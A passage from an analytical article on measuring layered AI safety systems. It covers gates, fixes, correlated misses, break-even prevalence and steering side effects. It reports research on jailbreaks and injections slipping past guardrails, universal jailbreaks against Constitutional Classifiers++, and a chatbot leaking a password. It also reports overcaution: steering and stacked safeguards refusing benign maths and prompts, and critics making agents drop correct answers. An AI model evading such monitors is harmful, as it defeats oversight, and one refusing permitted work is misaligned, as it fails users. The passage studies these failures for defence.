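The probe's false positive rate also depends heavily on the mix of benign data. On held-out benign datasets, it wrongly flagged 0.4% of prompts from Dolly, a set of general instructions, and 17.4% of emails from the Enron corpus. The average of these rates would be a poor estimate for either an assistant that answers general questions or one that reads a company's email.

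Fomin also compared the probe with existing guardrails. The table gives the share of each kind of attack that each caught and the share of benign prompts it flagged. The judge is Llama-3.1-8B prompted to classify the input. The probe's figures are for the stricter of two thresholds, with whole datasets held out.

| Guardrail | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Benign prompts flagged |
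|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama as judge | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| Fomin's probe | 64.7% | 59.5% | 53.1% | 3.7% |

When results differ this much between types of attack, the mix of attacks in a test can determine which guardrail scores higher. On a test with nine harmful requests for every jailbreak, Llama Guard would catch 91% and PromptGuard 2 would catch 38%. If the proportions were reversed, the same guardrails would catch 36% and 47%, respectively.

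Two other detectors did worse. ProtectAI's flagged 4.2% of benign prompts but caught no harmful requests and only 8% of indirect injections. Deepset's caught nearly everything but flagged 82.4% of benign prompts. In a test on indirect injections, the judge caught between 11% and 93% of them depending on its instructions, and its false-positive rate ranged from 0.5% to 18.9%.

Fomin works at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, and his comparison includes attacks that some of the products weren't built to detect. The gap between cross-validation and held-out datasets is better evidence than the ranking of products, because it appeared in all four models. But held-out datasets are not real traffic. Fomin acknowledges that his method understates how much performance drops in deployment if the datasets were built in similar ways, and that it could err in either direction if they are unlike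 production traffic. The method also doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt to the gate.

### Weighting failures by how often people ask

Prevalence also varies between kinds of harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. They propose multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by how common that category is in real use:

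calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

They took refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark of prohibited requests, and prevalence from WildChat. Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of the benchmark's requests for sexual content and 84.8% of those involving violence or extremism, which looks like similar performance. But sexual content made up 5.93% of WildChat and violence or extremism 0.79%. In a million queries, the method would predict about 11,500 failures involving sexual content and 1,200 involving violence or extremism. It would predict about 70 for hate and toxicity and only 11 for self-harm. (A table in the paper's main text swaps the refusal rates for sexual content and violence. The figures here follow its appendix.)

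Yu and colleagues say that the calibration preserves model rankings. This is true within a single category, because the calibration multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but adding the categories together can change the order. By overall refusal rate on the benchmark, Claude 3 Opus ranked second of 20 models and Llama 3 8B seventh. By the sum of the four calibrated frequencies, Opus falls to fifth and Llama 3 8B rises to third, because Opus refused fewer requests for sexual content and that category dominates the total. Some of this movement comes from dropping the benchmark's other categories. With the same four categories weighted equally, Opus is third and Llama 3 8B fourth, so weighting by prevalence moves Opus down two places and Llama 3 8B up one. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the ranking is useful only as an illustration.

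Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample and that they aren't trying to estimate risk precisely. Their method also assumes that a model fails as often on real requests in a category as on the benchmark's requests. Karne's results make this assumption doubtful, since changing only the wording raised the number of requests the model answered from 12 to 340.

Yu and colleagues also stress that frequency doesn't measure severity. Doubling the failure rate on extremist content might more than double the harm. On the figures for Haiku, a team that looked only at frequency would put about a thousand times as much effort into sexual content as into self-harm, which few people would defend. They therefore added severity weights to a separate benchmark on teenagers' mental health. They estimated that gpt-5.6-sol's potential harm in conversations about suicide attempts was about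 14 times that of claude-sonnet-5, although both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. Most of the difference came from ChatGPT's much larger share of users. This kind of estimate can help a company or regulator decide where to act first, but someone choosing the safer model for a new service would do better to compare failure rates.

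## How misses by the gate and failures of the fix combine

If a gate catches 90% of harmful conversations and a fix repairs 70% of the ones it receives, more than a third of the harm remains. In the running example, the pipeline repairs 630 of the 1,000 harmful conversations. The residual harm is the other 370, of which the gate misses 100 and the fix fails to repair 270.

If T is the true-positive rate and r is the repair rate, the pipeline prevents a share Tr of the harm. The share that remains is

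1 − Tr = (1 − T) + T(1 − r)

where 1 − T is the share that the gate misses and T(1 − r) is the share that it flags but the fix fails to repair. Both steps have to succeed, so the pipeline can't prevent more harm than its weaker part allows. A perfect fix would still leave 100 harmful conversations, and a perfect gate would leave 300 if the fix worked equally well on the extra cases. The developers of this system would probably gain more from improving the fix. To prevent 90% of the harm with two equally good parts, each would need a rate of about 95%. To prevent 99%, each would need about 99.5%.

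### When the two rates can be multiplied

Multiplying 90% by 70% gives the exact answer here because the repair rate counts only cases that the gate flagged. Teams often measure the parts separately, for example by running the fix on a whole benchmark of harmful prompts, including those the gate would have missed. Let A be the repair rate measured that way, on all harmful cases. Then

share of harm prevented = T × A + C

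where C is the covariance, across harmful cases, between being flagged and being repairable. It is positive if the fix works better on the cases that the gate flags than on those it misses.

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of harmful request, blatant and subtle, and that flagging and repair are unrelated within each kind.

| Kind of request | Flagged | Repaired if the fix runs | Harm prevented |
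|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Subtle | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Average | 90% | 70% | 65% |

The product of the two averages is 63%, but the pipeline prevents 65%. The two-point difference is the covariance between the flagging and repair rates. Each kind of request is 10 points from the average flagging rate and 20 points from the average repair rate, in the same direction, so the covariance is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If the fix instead repaired 50% of the blatant requests and 90% of the subtle ones, the averages would stay the same, but the covariance would be −0.02 and the pipeline would prevent 61%. Residual harm would then be 390 conversations per thousand instead of 350.

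A positive covariance between misses by the gate and failures of the fix seems likely when the fix passes the request to a second model, because the same indirect wording may get past both the gate and that model, as it often did with Llama Guard 3 and Gemma in Karne's tests. The covariance could be negative when the gate checks the model's reply, because the gate might be best at catching long, detailed answers, which may be the hardest to rewrite safely.

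Medical researchers who use two tests in sequence face the same problem. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests are positively dependent, the second detects a larger share of infections among people who tested positive on the first. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of paratuberculosis in sheep, adds a covariance term to the product of the two sensitivities, as in the formula above.

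The accuracy of each test limits how large the covariance can be, as *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* points out. With T at 90% and A at 70%, the pipeline must prevent between 60% and 70% of the harm. It prevents 70% if the fix would have failed on every case the gate misses, and 60% if the fix would have repaired them all. So separately measured rates can give a decent rough estimate for one gate and one fix, but they are much less reliable for several gates that back each other up.

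### Two gates in parallel or in series

Two gates can work in parallel, so that a flag from either triggers the fix, or in series, so that both must flag the case. In parallel, harm gets past the gates only if both miss it. If their miss rates are m₁ and m₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the chance of this as

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two gates' misses. With ρ at zero, only the product remains.

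The table shows results for the million conversations when a second gate is added with the same error rates as the first. The correlated figures use a ρ of 0.43. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports this as the median between the misses of language-model judges, under the stricter of two definitions of a miss. Using the same value for false alarms is an assumption.

| Arrangement | Harmful missed, independent | Harmful missed, correlated | Benign flagged, independent | Benign flagged, correlated |
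|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gate | 100 | 100 | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Either gate is enough | 10 | 49 | 19,880 | 15,627 |
| Both must flag | 190 | 151 | 100 | 4,353 |

In parallel, correlated errors produce about five times as many missed cases as independent errors would. In series, correlation has an even larger effect on false alarms. Requiring a second gate to confirm each flag would raise precision from 8.3% to only 16% if errors are correlated, compared with 89% if they are independent.

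Even a good second gate can't make up for a weak fix. With two gates in parallel and correlated misses, 951 of the 1,000 harmful conversations would reach the fix. If the fix repaired 70% of those, 334 conversations would remain harmful, compared with 370 with one gate.

### Why layered checks look safer than they are

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example of how much safer a system looks if its safeguards are assumed to fail independently. A single safeguard fails 1% of the time, but several together all fail only once in ten billion times, which would take five safeguards. If just 1 case in 1,000 defeats all five for the same reason, the true failure rate is at least ten million times higher.

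Failures can coincide even if the gates have nothing in common, simply because some cases are harder than others. Suppose two gates each miss 2% of ordinary harmful cases and 82% of difficult ones, and one harmful case in ten is difficult. Each gate's overall miss rate is 10%. If their errors on any given case are independent, the chance that both miss is

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² ≈ 6.8%

rather than the 1% that multiplying the overall rates would give. In general, two gates that find the same cases difficult miss together at a rate equal to the square of their average miss rate plus the variance of that rate across cases.

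Software engineers met this problem when they tried to make systems more reliable by running several independently developed versions of a program. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that this is more reliable than using a single version, but no agreement about how much more. Developing the versions by different methods can help, because what is difficult for one method may be easy for another. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that a system built this way need not be less reliable than it would be if its versions failed independently, because its reliability depends on the covariance between the versions, which can be negative.

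Yang measured something similar for gates that check the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database. One gate was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. On 560 actions that the gates should have blocked, the rules missed 13.4% and one judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% missed 5.2% together, compared with the 1.1% expected from independent errors. Combining judges from different companies helped little.

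A gate's accuracy on its own was also a poor predictor of how many more harmful actions it would catch when added to other gates. An extra pack of rules for cloud services lowered the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed. Adding the original rules to three judges caught 17 to 28 more harmful actions, depending on which three judges Yang started with, while adding the remaining judge instead caught 0 to 13 more.

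These results leave open whether rules and judges fail independently. Yang detected no correlation between their failures, but the intervals were too wide to rule one out, and no attacker was adapting to the gates. On a separate collection of risky code, where every gate missed most cases, the misses by rules and judges were only about halfway between independence and complete overlap. Rules can also miss many cases even if they fail independently of judges. They missed 52.9% of one set of actions they weren't written for.

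Measured miss rates also depend on how an evaluation counts referrals to a human. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to a human. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they counted as misses, and the choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions. In the terms used here, a referral is a flag and the human review is the fix, so counting every referral as a success assumes a repair rate of 100%.

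Even measuring how the gates' failures overlap may not be enough to predict how the assembled system will behave. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, first one at a time and then together. Multiplying the individual failure rates gives an estimate that about 14% of the harmful requests would succeed against all six, but 47.3% did so in the separate tests. When they attacked the assembled system, 57.3% succeeded, compared with 64.7% against the best single safeguard.

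Some of those safeguards change the prompt or the way the model generates its answer, so the others receive different inputs than they did when tested alone. This also affected benign requests. With a seventh safeguard added, the system refused 83 of 100 benign prompts, although only 60 had been refused by any safeguard on its own. The prompts were benign counterparts of harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals. The model and several of the safeguards are also weak by current standards, but any system whose layers alter each other's inputs could behave this way.

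### When repeated checking can drive failures down

A retry system can keep generating answers until one passes. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) studies a version in which several copies of a language model vote on each answer. If too few approve, the generator writes a new answer and they vote again. With enough voters and a suitable approval threshold, the share of bad answers that get through can fall exponentially as the computation used for checking increases.

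Their proof requires that the answer the checkers are most likely to approve be a safe one, but the checkers don't otherwise have to be very accurate. Adding votes then keeps lowering a bad answer's chance of passing relative to that safe answer's. If the checkers approve some bad answer more often than any safe one, extra votes can't get rid of it, and a strict enough threshold would let through little else.

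Watts and Sokol compare two ways of predicting the failure rate. The simpler one uses the average approval rate for good answers and the average for bad ones. The other gives each sampled answer its own approval rate, which allows for bad answers that are unusually convincing. They tested both on a customer-service chatbot built on GPT-3.5, which revealed a secret password in 11 of 50 attempts without checks. With six checkers, 3.2% of 1,000 approved answers revealed it. The simpler method had predicted 2.2% and the other 4.2%. (The paper says that four approvals were needed, but its predictions match a threshold of three.)

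The difference matters more at very low failure rates. Under the simpler method, each tenfold reduction in the chatbot's failures would take about 3.5 times the resources needed to generate one unchecked answer. Allowing for convincing bad answers raises that to 13.4 times. Both methods can be extrapolated to one failure in a trillion, but they rely on data from only 50 answers, 11 of them bad. If 1 answer in 1,000 were bad but passed the checkers as reliably as good answers do, a sample of 50 would probably include none of them, and the failure rate could not fall much below 0.1%.

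### Constitutional Classifiers++ as a cascade

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a system designed to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An activation probe monitors each reply, and if its score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, also examines the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%, and the system refuses if that score is too high.

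During a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, ending on January 1, 2026, the probe escalated roughly 55,000 of every million queries (about 5.5%) and the full system flagged roughly 500 (0.05%), without affecting users. A false alarm by the probe only adds some computation, but a miss is final because the classifier runs only on queries the probe escalates. If the probe escalated 98% of harmful queries and the full system then flagged 92% of those, the cascade's true-positive rate would be about 90%.

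The two detectors also use different inputs, since the classifier reads the conversation as text and the probe reads the protected model's internal state. On attempted attacks, their scores were less correlated than those of two text classifiers of different sizes. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. This fits Yang's finding that different kinds of gate complement each other better than similar ones. However, Cunningham and colleagues measured the correlation between scores, not between misses at the threshold in use. They also chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which may overstate the benefit, although equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and classifier.

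To test robustness, they paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, strategies that work on most questions in a dangerous area. They counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. An answer was sufficiently detailed if it scored at least half as well as an unprotected model's. The table compares four successive systems.

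| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Relative computing cost | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

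The saving in computation is large and clear, but the improvement in robustness is less certain because the final system's rate is based on a single discovered vulnerability. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and if discoveries were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the payments and half the questions before testing the two cascades.

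No one in the program found a strategy that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions from either the final system or the cascade of text classifiers. However, experts outside the program later found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The refusal rates and the vulnerability rates come from different populations. Ordinary users wrote the queries behind the 0.05%, while people trying to defeat the system made the 198,000 attempts. Neither kind of rate is a true-positive rate, so the two can't be combined into an estimate of residual harm. A vulnerability rate measures how often attackers discover a strategy that works, and a single strategy could be used many times once it is known.

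The flag rate limits wrongful refusals to 500 per million queries, even if every flag is wrong. But it doesn't determine the system's precision, which would be at most 0.2% if only one query in a million were harmful.

A refusal may also come too late. In tests on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attacks, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point during the reply. They acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed, since some harmful text could appear before the flag. This way of counting again assumes a repair rate of 100%.

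### Finding out which part is at fault

When a pipeline leaves too much harm, developers can compare it with versions that have a different gate or none at all. The table shows the expected results of this comparison for the 1,000 harmful conversations, assuming the fix would repair 70% of those the real gate flags and 70% of those it misses.

| Version tested | Conversations still harmful |
|---|---|
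| No fix | 1,000 |
| Random gate with the same flag rate | 992 |
| Actual gate | 370 |
| Perfect gate | 300 |
| Fix applied to everything | 300 |

Applying the fix to every conversation shows how much harm remains when no harmful case is missed. Here, 300 conversations stay harmful. A perfect gate would leave the same 300, and would differ only in sparing benign conversations any damage from the fix. The actual gate leaves 370, so most of the remaining harm is due to the fix. Although the actual gate misses 100 harmful conversations, a perfect gate would prevent harm in only 70 of them, because the fix would fail on the other 30.

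A random gate with the same flag rate shows how much harm the fix would prevent if the gate had no information about which cases were harmful. This baseline is easy to beat when harm is rare. The running gate flags about 1.1% of all traffic, so a random gate at that rate would prevent less than 1% of the harm. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and benign cases, the running gate would flag 45.5% of them, and a random gate at that rate would prevent about 32% of the harm. On such a test, a gate that looked useful compared with no intervention might not look much better than chance.

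Developers can often get all of these results from two runs over every case, one with the fix off and one with it on. They can then evaluate any gate by using the outcome with the fix for cases the gate would flag and the outcome without it for the rest. They may need to repeat each run several times because a model's answers vary. The shortcut fails if applying the fix changes the gate's later inputs, as it can in a long conversation or when steering affects the rest of an answer.

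Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, had to run each gate separately for this reason. Their gates control whether a steering vector is applied at each token (a word or part of a word) as the model writes. They changed only how the gate chose tokens, and kept the vector, its strength and the share of tokens steered the same. They compared no steering, steering every token, a random gate and several gates that used information about the text. They tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, aiming either to reduce toxicity or to make the text express fear or sadness.

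Two gates worked best. One steered the tokens at which the model's activations were furthest from the desired behavior. The other also used roughly the last five tokens, so it steered more when the text had been drifting from that behavior for a while. When only a small share of tokens could be steered, these gates changed the model's behavior two to three times as much as the random gate did.

In one test on Gemma, steering half the tokens at random reduced the toxicity score by 0.12, while steering half the tokens using the gate with memory reduced it by 0.24. Since the fix and the amount of steering were the same, the difference must come from which tokens were steered. Without memory, the gate reduced the score by 0.21, so most of the gain over random steering came from using the current token.

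The gates also affected the quality of ordinary answers. When every token was steered, a judge model preferred Gemma's steered answers to general instructions over its unsteered ones only 43% of the time. When half the tokens were steered, it preferred the steered answers 50% of the time with the random gate and 56% with the gate with memory. A team that tested only full steering might have blamed the steering vector for lower quality that a better gate could avoid.

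These gates had an easier task than a gate that looks for rare harm. Eshraghi and colleagues steered between 10% and 90% of tokens, and in the behavioral tests they wanted to change the answer to every prompt. They also had no perfect gate for comparison, so the results don't show how much better the choice of tokens could get. A perfect gate would be hard to build because steering one token can change every token after it, and there are too many combinations to try them all.

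## When the intervention does more good than harm

In the running example, the intervention prevents 630 harmful outcomes in a million conversations and spoils about 500 good answers. If the two count equally, it does slightly more good than harm. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the same gate and fix would prevent only 63 harmful outcomes but still spoil about 500 good answers, because the number of benign conversations would hardly change.

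### Break-even prevalence

If d is the damage rate, the intervention prevents harm in a share pTr of all cases and makes a share (1 − p)Fd worse. At the break-even prevalence, these are equal:

p / (1 − p) = Fd / (Tr)

With the example's figures, the right-hand side is 0.0005 / 0.63, so the break-even prevalence is about 1 in 1,260. Its prevalence of 1 in 1,000 isn't far above that. If the damage rate were 7% instead of 5%, the intervention would spoil 699 answers and do more harm than good.

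An equivalent condition uses only the flagged cases. If q is the gate's precision, a flag prevents harm with probability qr and does damage with probability (1 − q)d. The intervention therefore does more good than harm when

q > d / (r + d)

The running fix needs a precision of at least 6.7% to do more good than harm. The gate's precision is 8.3% at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and 0.9% at 1 in 10,000, so the fix meets that threshold only at the higher prevalence.

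Few people would count a harmful outcome and a spoiled answer equally. For example, a phishing email that reaches a bank's customers is worse than a clumsy version of a genuine notice. Let v be the number of spoiled answers that would be as bad as one harmful outcome. The break-even odds are then Fd / (Trv), and the precision needed is d / (vr + d). At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the intervention in the running example is worthwhile if v is at least about 8. If v is 100, it is worthwhile down to a prevalence of about 1 in 126,000.

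### Interrupting AI agents that seem about to fail

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak et al., 2026) applied this kind of accounting to AI agents, counting task failures instead of harms. A second model, the critic, monitored each agent and interrupted when it predicted failure. The table compares outcomes with and without the critic for one agent, Qwen-3-8B, on 100 questions from HotPotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts.

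| | Fails with the critic | Succeeds with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without the critic | 35 | 7 (recoveries) |
| Succeeds without the critic | 11 (disruptions) | 47 |

The recovery rate is 7 out of 42, or 17%, and the disruption rate is 11 out of 58, or 19%. Overall, success fell from 58% to 54%. If p now stands for the failure rate without the critic, r for the recovery rate and d for the disruption rate, then

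change in success rate = pr − (1 − p)d

and the critic helps when p > d / (r + d). Here the agent would have had to fail more than 53% of the time for the critic to help, and it failed only 42%.

Recovery and disruption rates cover all tasks, not just those the gate flags, so this condition differs from the similar one for precision. If the critic affects only the tasks it interrupts, the recovery rate is the true-positive rate times the repair rate, and the disruption rate is the false-positive rate times the damage rate. (In practice, some outcomes also change by chance between runs.) In the running example, these products are 63% and 0.05%, which again give a break-even prevalence of about 1 in 1,260.

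The 19% disruption rate can be partly split into a false-positive rate and a damage rate. The critic interrupted 78 of the 100 tasks at least three times, but only 42 would have failed without it. It therefore wrongly interrupted at least 36 of the 58 tasks that would have succeeded, a false-positive rate of at least 62%. Dividing 19% by 62% gives a damage rate of at most 31%.

That false-positive rate is surprisingly high for a critic with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94. But the area measures how well the critic ranks cases, not how often it interrupts at the chosen threshold of 60% predicted failure probability. The critic also has many chances to raise a false alarm, because the agent takes up to 15 steps.

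Vasudev and colleagues tested three agents on three benchmarks. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. They ran each version with and without calibrating the critic's probabilities, which made four variants.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success without the critic | Success across the four variants |
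|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100 questions) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.0% |
| GAIA (30 general assistant tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld (202 simulated household tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
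| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

On GAIA, even the best variant lowered MiniMax's score by 30 percentage points. Interrupted agents often abandoned answers that were already right. When asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, Qwen immediately identified Laurie Metcalf, but the interruptions led it to search until it ran out of steps without giving a final answer. With MiniMax on HotPotQA, the share of unanswered questions rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. All the disruptions occurred on tasks that the agent would have solved within its first two steps.

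The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen on ALFWorld, where that agent nearly always failed. Even this gain is uncertain because it came from the best of four variants, and correcting for that would raise its p-value from 0.014 to about 0.06. The test could reliably detect only effects of about 4 points or more. For the other two agents on ALFWorld, three of the eight results were slightly worse than with no critic.

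On HotPotQA, Vasudev and colleagues also tried a random gate that interrupted Qwen about as often as the critic did. Qwen succeeded 49.0% of the time with the random gate, 51.0% with the critic and 57.0% with neither. They conclude that most of the harm comes from the interruptions rather than from poor predictions. However, a gate that interrupts most tasks can't differ much from a random one, so a more selective critic might do better. Raising the threshold alone didn't achieve this. Qwen succeeded 54% of the time at the best threshold and 48% at the highest threshold of 90%.

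A perfect gate would interrupt only the tasks that were going to fail. The table shows what it would achieve on HotPotQA with calibrated rollback. The last three columns are calculated from the others, with the perfect gate's gain equal to the share of tasks recovered.

| Agent | Failure rate without the critic | Change with the critic | Change with a perfect gate | Recovery rate | Disruption rate | Break-even failure rate |
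|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 43% | −2.3 points | +7.7 points | 18% | 18% | 50% |
| GLM-4.7 | 30% | −1.7 points | +4.7 points | 16% | 9% | 36% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 36% | −26.0 points | +4.0 points | 11% | 47% | 81% |

All three agents failed less often than their break-even rates, so the critic made them worse. The perfect gate's gains are small because the fix rarely works. Running each task twice and always picking the better attempt would gain more, between 6.7 and 11.0 points. (Vasudev and colleagues also report counts of recoveries and disruptions pooled over HotPotQA and GAIA. Those counts would mean that GLM gained 14 points, which contradicts their measured success rates.)

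They recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before turning a critic on. In their pilot of 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen failed about 89% of the time, the recovery rate was about 12% and the disruption rate about 56%. Those rates put the break-even failure rate at about 82%, below Qwen's, so the pilot correctly predicted that the critic would help on the full benchmark. But the pilot's recovery and disruption rates, combined with Qwen's failure rate on the full benchmark, imply a gain of about 8 points, whereas the actual gain was 2.8. The disruption rate was also hard to estimate because Qwen rarely succeeded. The reported percentages fit 16 successful runs, of which the critic disrupted 9.

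These failures were ordinary mistakes that occurred in 30% to 94% of tasks. If a behavior occurred in only 1 in 1,000 tasks, a critic with GLM's recovery rate of 16% would need a disruption rate below 0.016% to do more good than harm, and GLM's was 9%. A pilot of 50 tasks would also be little use for a behavior that rare, because it would probably contain no harmful cases.

### Side effects of steering

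A fix that steers the model's activations can damage an answer in less obvious ways than one that interrupts it. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering one behavior changed others in three small open models. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviors, such as explanation depth and disclosure of uncertainty. Steering a single behavior significantly changed about 22 to 33 others on average. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the range of steering strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random steering vectors.

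Some side effects do no damage. Most often, answers became more elaborate or more terse, which many users might not mind. The number of side effects also varied. In one model, steering towards taking initiative changed 36 other behaviors, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed only 9.

Side effects on safety are harder to dismiss. Developers sometimes check whether a steering vector points in a similar direction to the model's refusal vector, assuming that dissimilar vectors won't affect refusals. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that similarity and the measured effect on refusal, so a vector could pass this check and still weaken refusals.

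Steering every token of every answer can cause side effects in any of them. A gate confines those side effects to flagged cases, which was the idea behind conditional activation steering (CAST) in 2024. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* explains that developers can also combine several conditions, or reverse one so that the model refuses everything outside a chosen topic.

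The gate determines how much benign traffic this protects. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that models with CAST scored 0% on two sets of mathematics problems. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for most of these problems fell on the harmful side of CAST's threshold, so the model refused to answer them. A developer who tested only on ordinary chat and alarming-looking prompts might have missed this failure.

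CAST can also intervene too rarely. In tests reported in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), CAST left the abilities of Gemma 2 2B intact but reduced toxicity only a little, because the gate often didn't trigger. Stronger steering couldn't help in the cases the gate missed. The paper's method, DSAS, replaces the on-off gate with a probe that sets the steering strength according to how strongly it detects the undesired behavior.

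Developers can add GAPS, which gates individual neurons, to either method. It steers only neurons whose activations differ reliably between desired and undesired text. Fereidouni and colleagues, who developed GAPS, compared methods at the steering strength that reduced toxicity most within two limits on side effects. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, could rise by at most 5%. The average probability the model assigned to correct answers on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, could fall by at most 3%.

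| Method | Toxic answers, Gemma-3 4B | Toxic answers, Qwen-3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| CAST | 3.70% | 3.56% |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 2.12% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% | 2.32% |

For a similar loss of general ability, adding GAPS to a gate left between 14% and 60% as many toxic answers as using the gate alone. One limitation for rare behavior is that GAPS treats desired and undesired text as equally likely before using information from a neuron. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest that developers who expect mostly benign text could lower the starting probability of undesired text, but they haven't tested how well this works.

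The limit on side effects also relies on averages, which can hide damage to particular kinds of prompt. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected harmful requests that each model had answered. For each request, they generated 19 harmful variants and 10 benign neighbors, five with a similar structure and five that reused its alarming words. They tested four steering methods, including CAST, and found that MMLU scores could stay nearly the same while the model refused many more of the benign neighbors. Prompts like these neighbors are probably a small share of most services' traffic, so the overall damage could still be small, though it might not be for a security team or a toxicology lab.

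### Choosing a threshold by net benefit

Doctors face a similar choice when they decide how high a patient's risk should be before they order a biopsy. In 2006, Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, which compares tests by their net benefit. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives a formula that, in the symbols used here, is

net benefit = pT − (1 − p)Fw

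where w is the cost of a false alarm relative to the benefit of a correct one. Its value comes from the threshold probability, the lowest probability of disease at which intervening is worthwhile. A doctor who would order a biopsy at a 10% risk but not below it is treating one missed cancer as equal to nine unnecessary biopsies, so w is 1/9.

For a gated intervention, w is d / (vr). If a spoiled answer and a harmful outcome are equally bad, w is 0.05 / 0.7, or 1/14. Suppose developers can also run the gate at a stricter threshold, where it catches 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.2% of benign ones. The table shows the net benefit per million conversations, in units of one correctly flagged harmful conversation.

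| | Current threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged | 900 | 800 |
| Benign conversations flagged | 9,990 | 1,998 |
| Net benefit if v = 1 | 900 − 9,990/14 = 186 | 800 − 1,998/14 = 657 |
| Net benefit if v = 10 | 900 − 9,990/140 = 829 | 800 − 1,998/140 = 786 |

The stricter threshold is better if a harmful outcome is only as bad as one spoiled answer, but the current threshold is better if it is as bad as ten. The two thresholds are equally good when v, the number of spoiled answers that are as bad as one harmful outcome, is about 5.7. A team therefore only has to agree on whether v is above or below 5.7.

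With equal weights, the current threshold passes the break-even test but is still a poor choice. Compared with the stricter threshold, it flags another 100 harmful conversations and 7,992 benign ones. Those extra flags have a precision of only 1.2%, well below the 6.7% the fix needs to break even. The current threshold passes overall only because the flags above the stricter threshold are more accurate.

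If the gate produces probabilities that are well calibrated for real traffic, developers can flag every case whose probability of harm exceeds d / (vr + d). At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, a gate calibrated on equal numbers of harmful and benign cases would output 98.6% for a case whose real probability of harm is only 6.7%.

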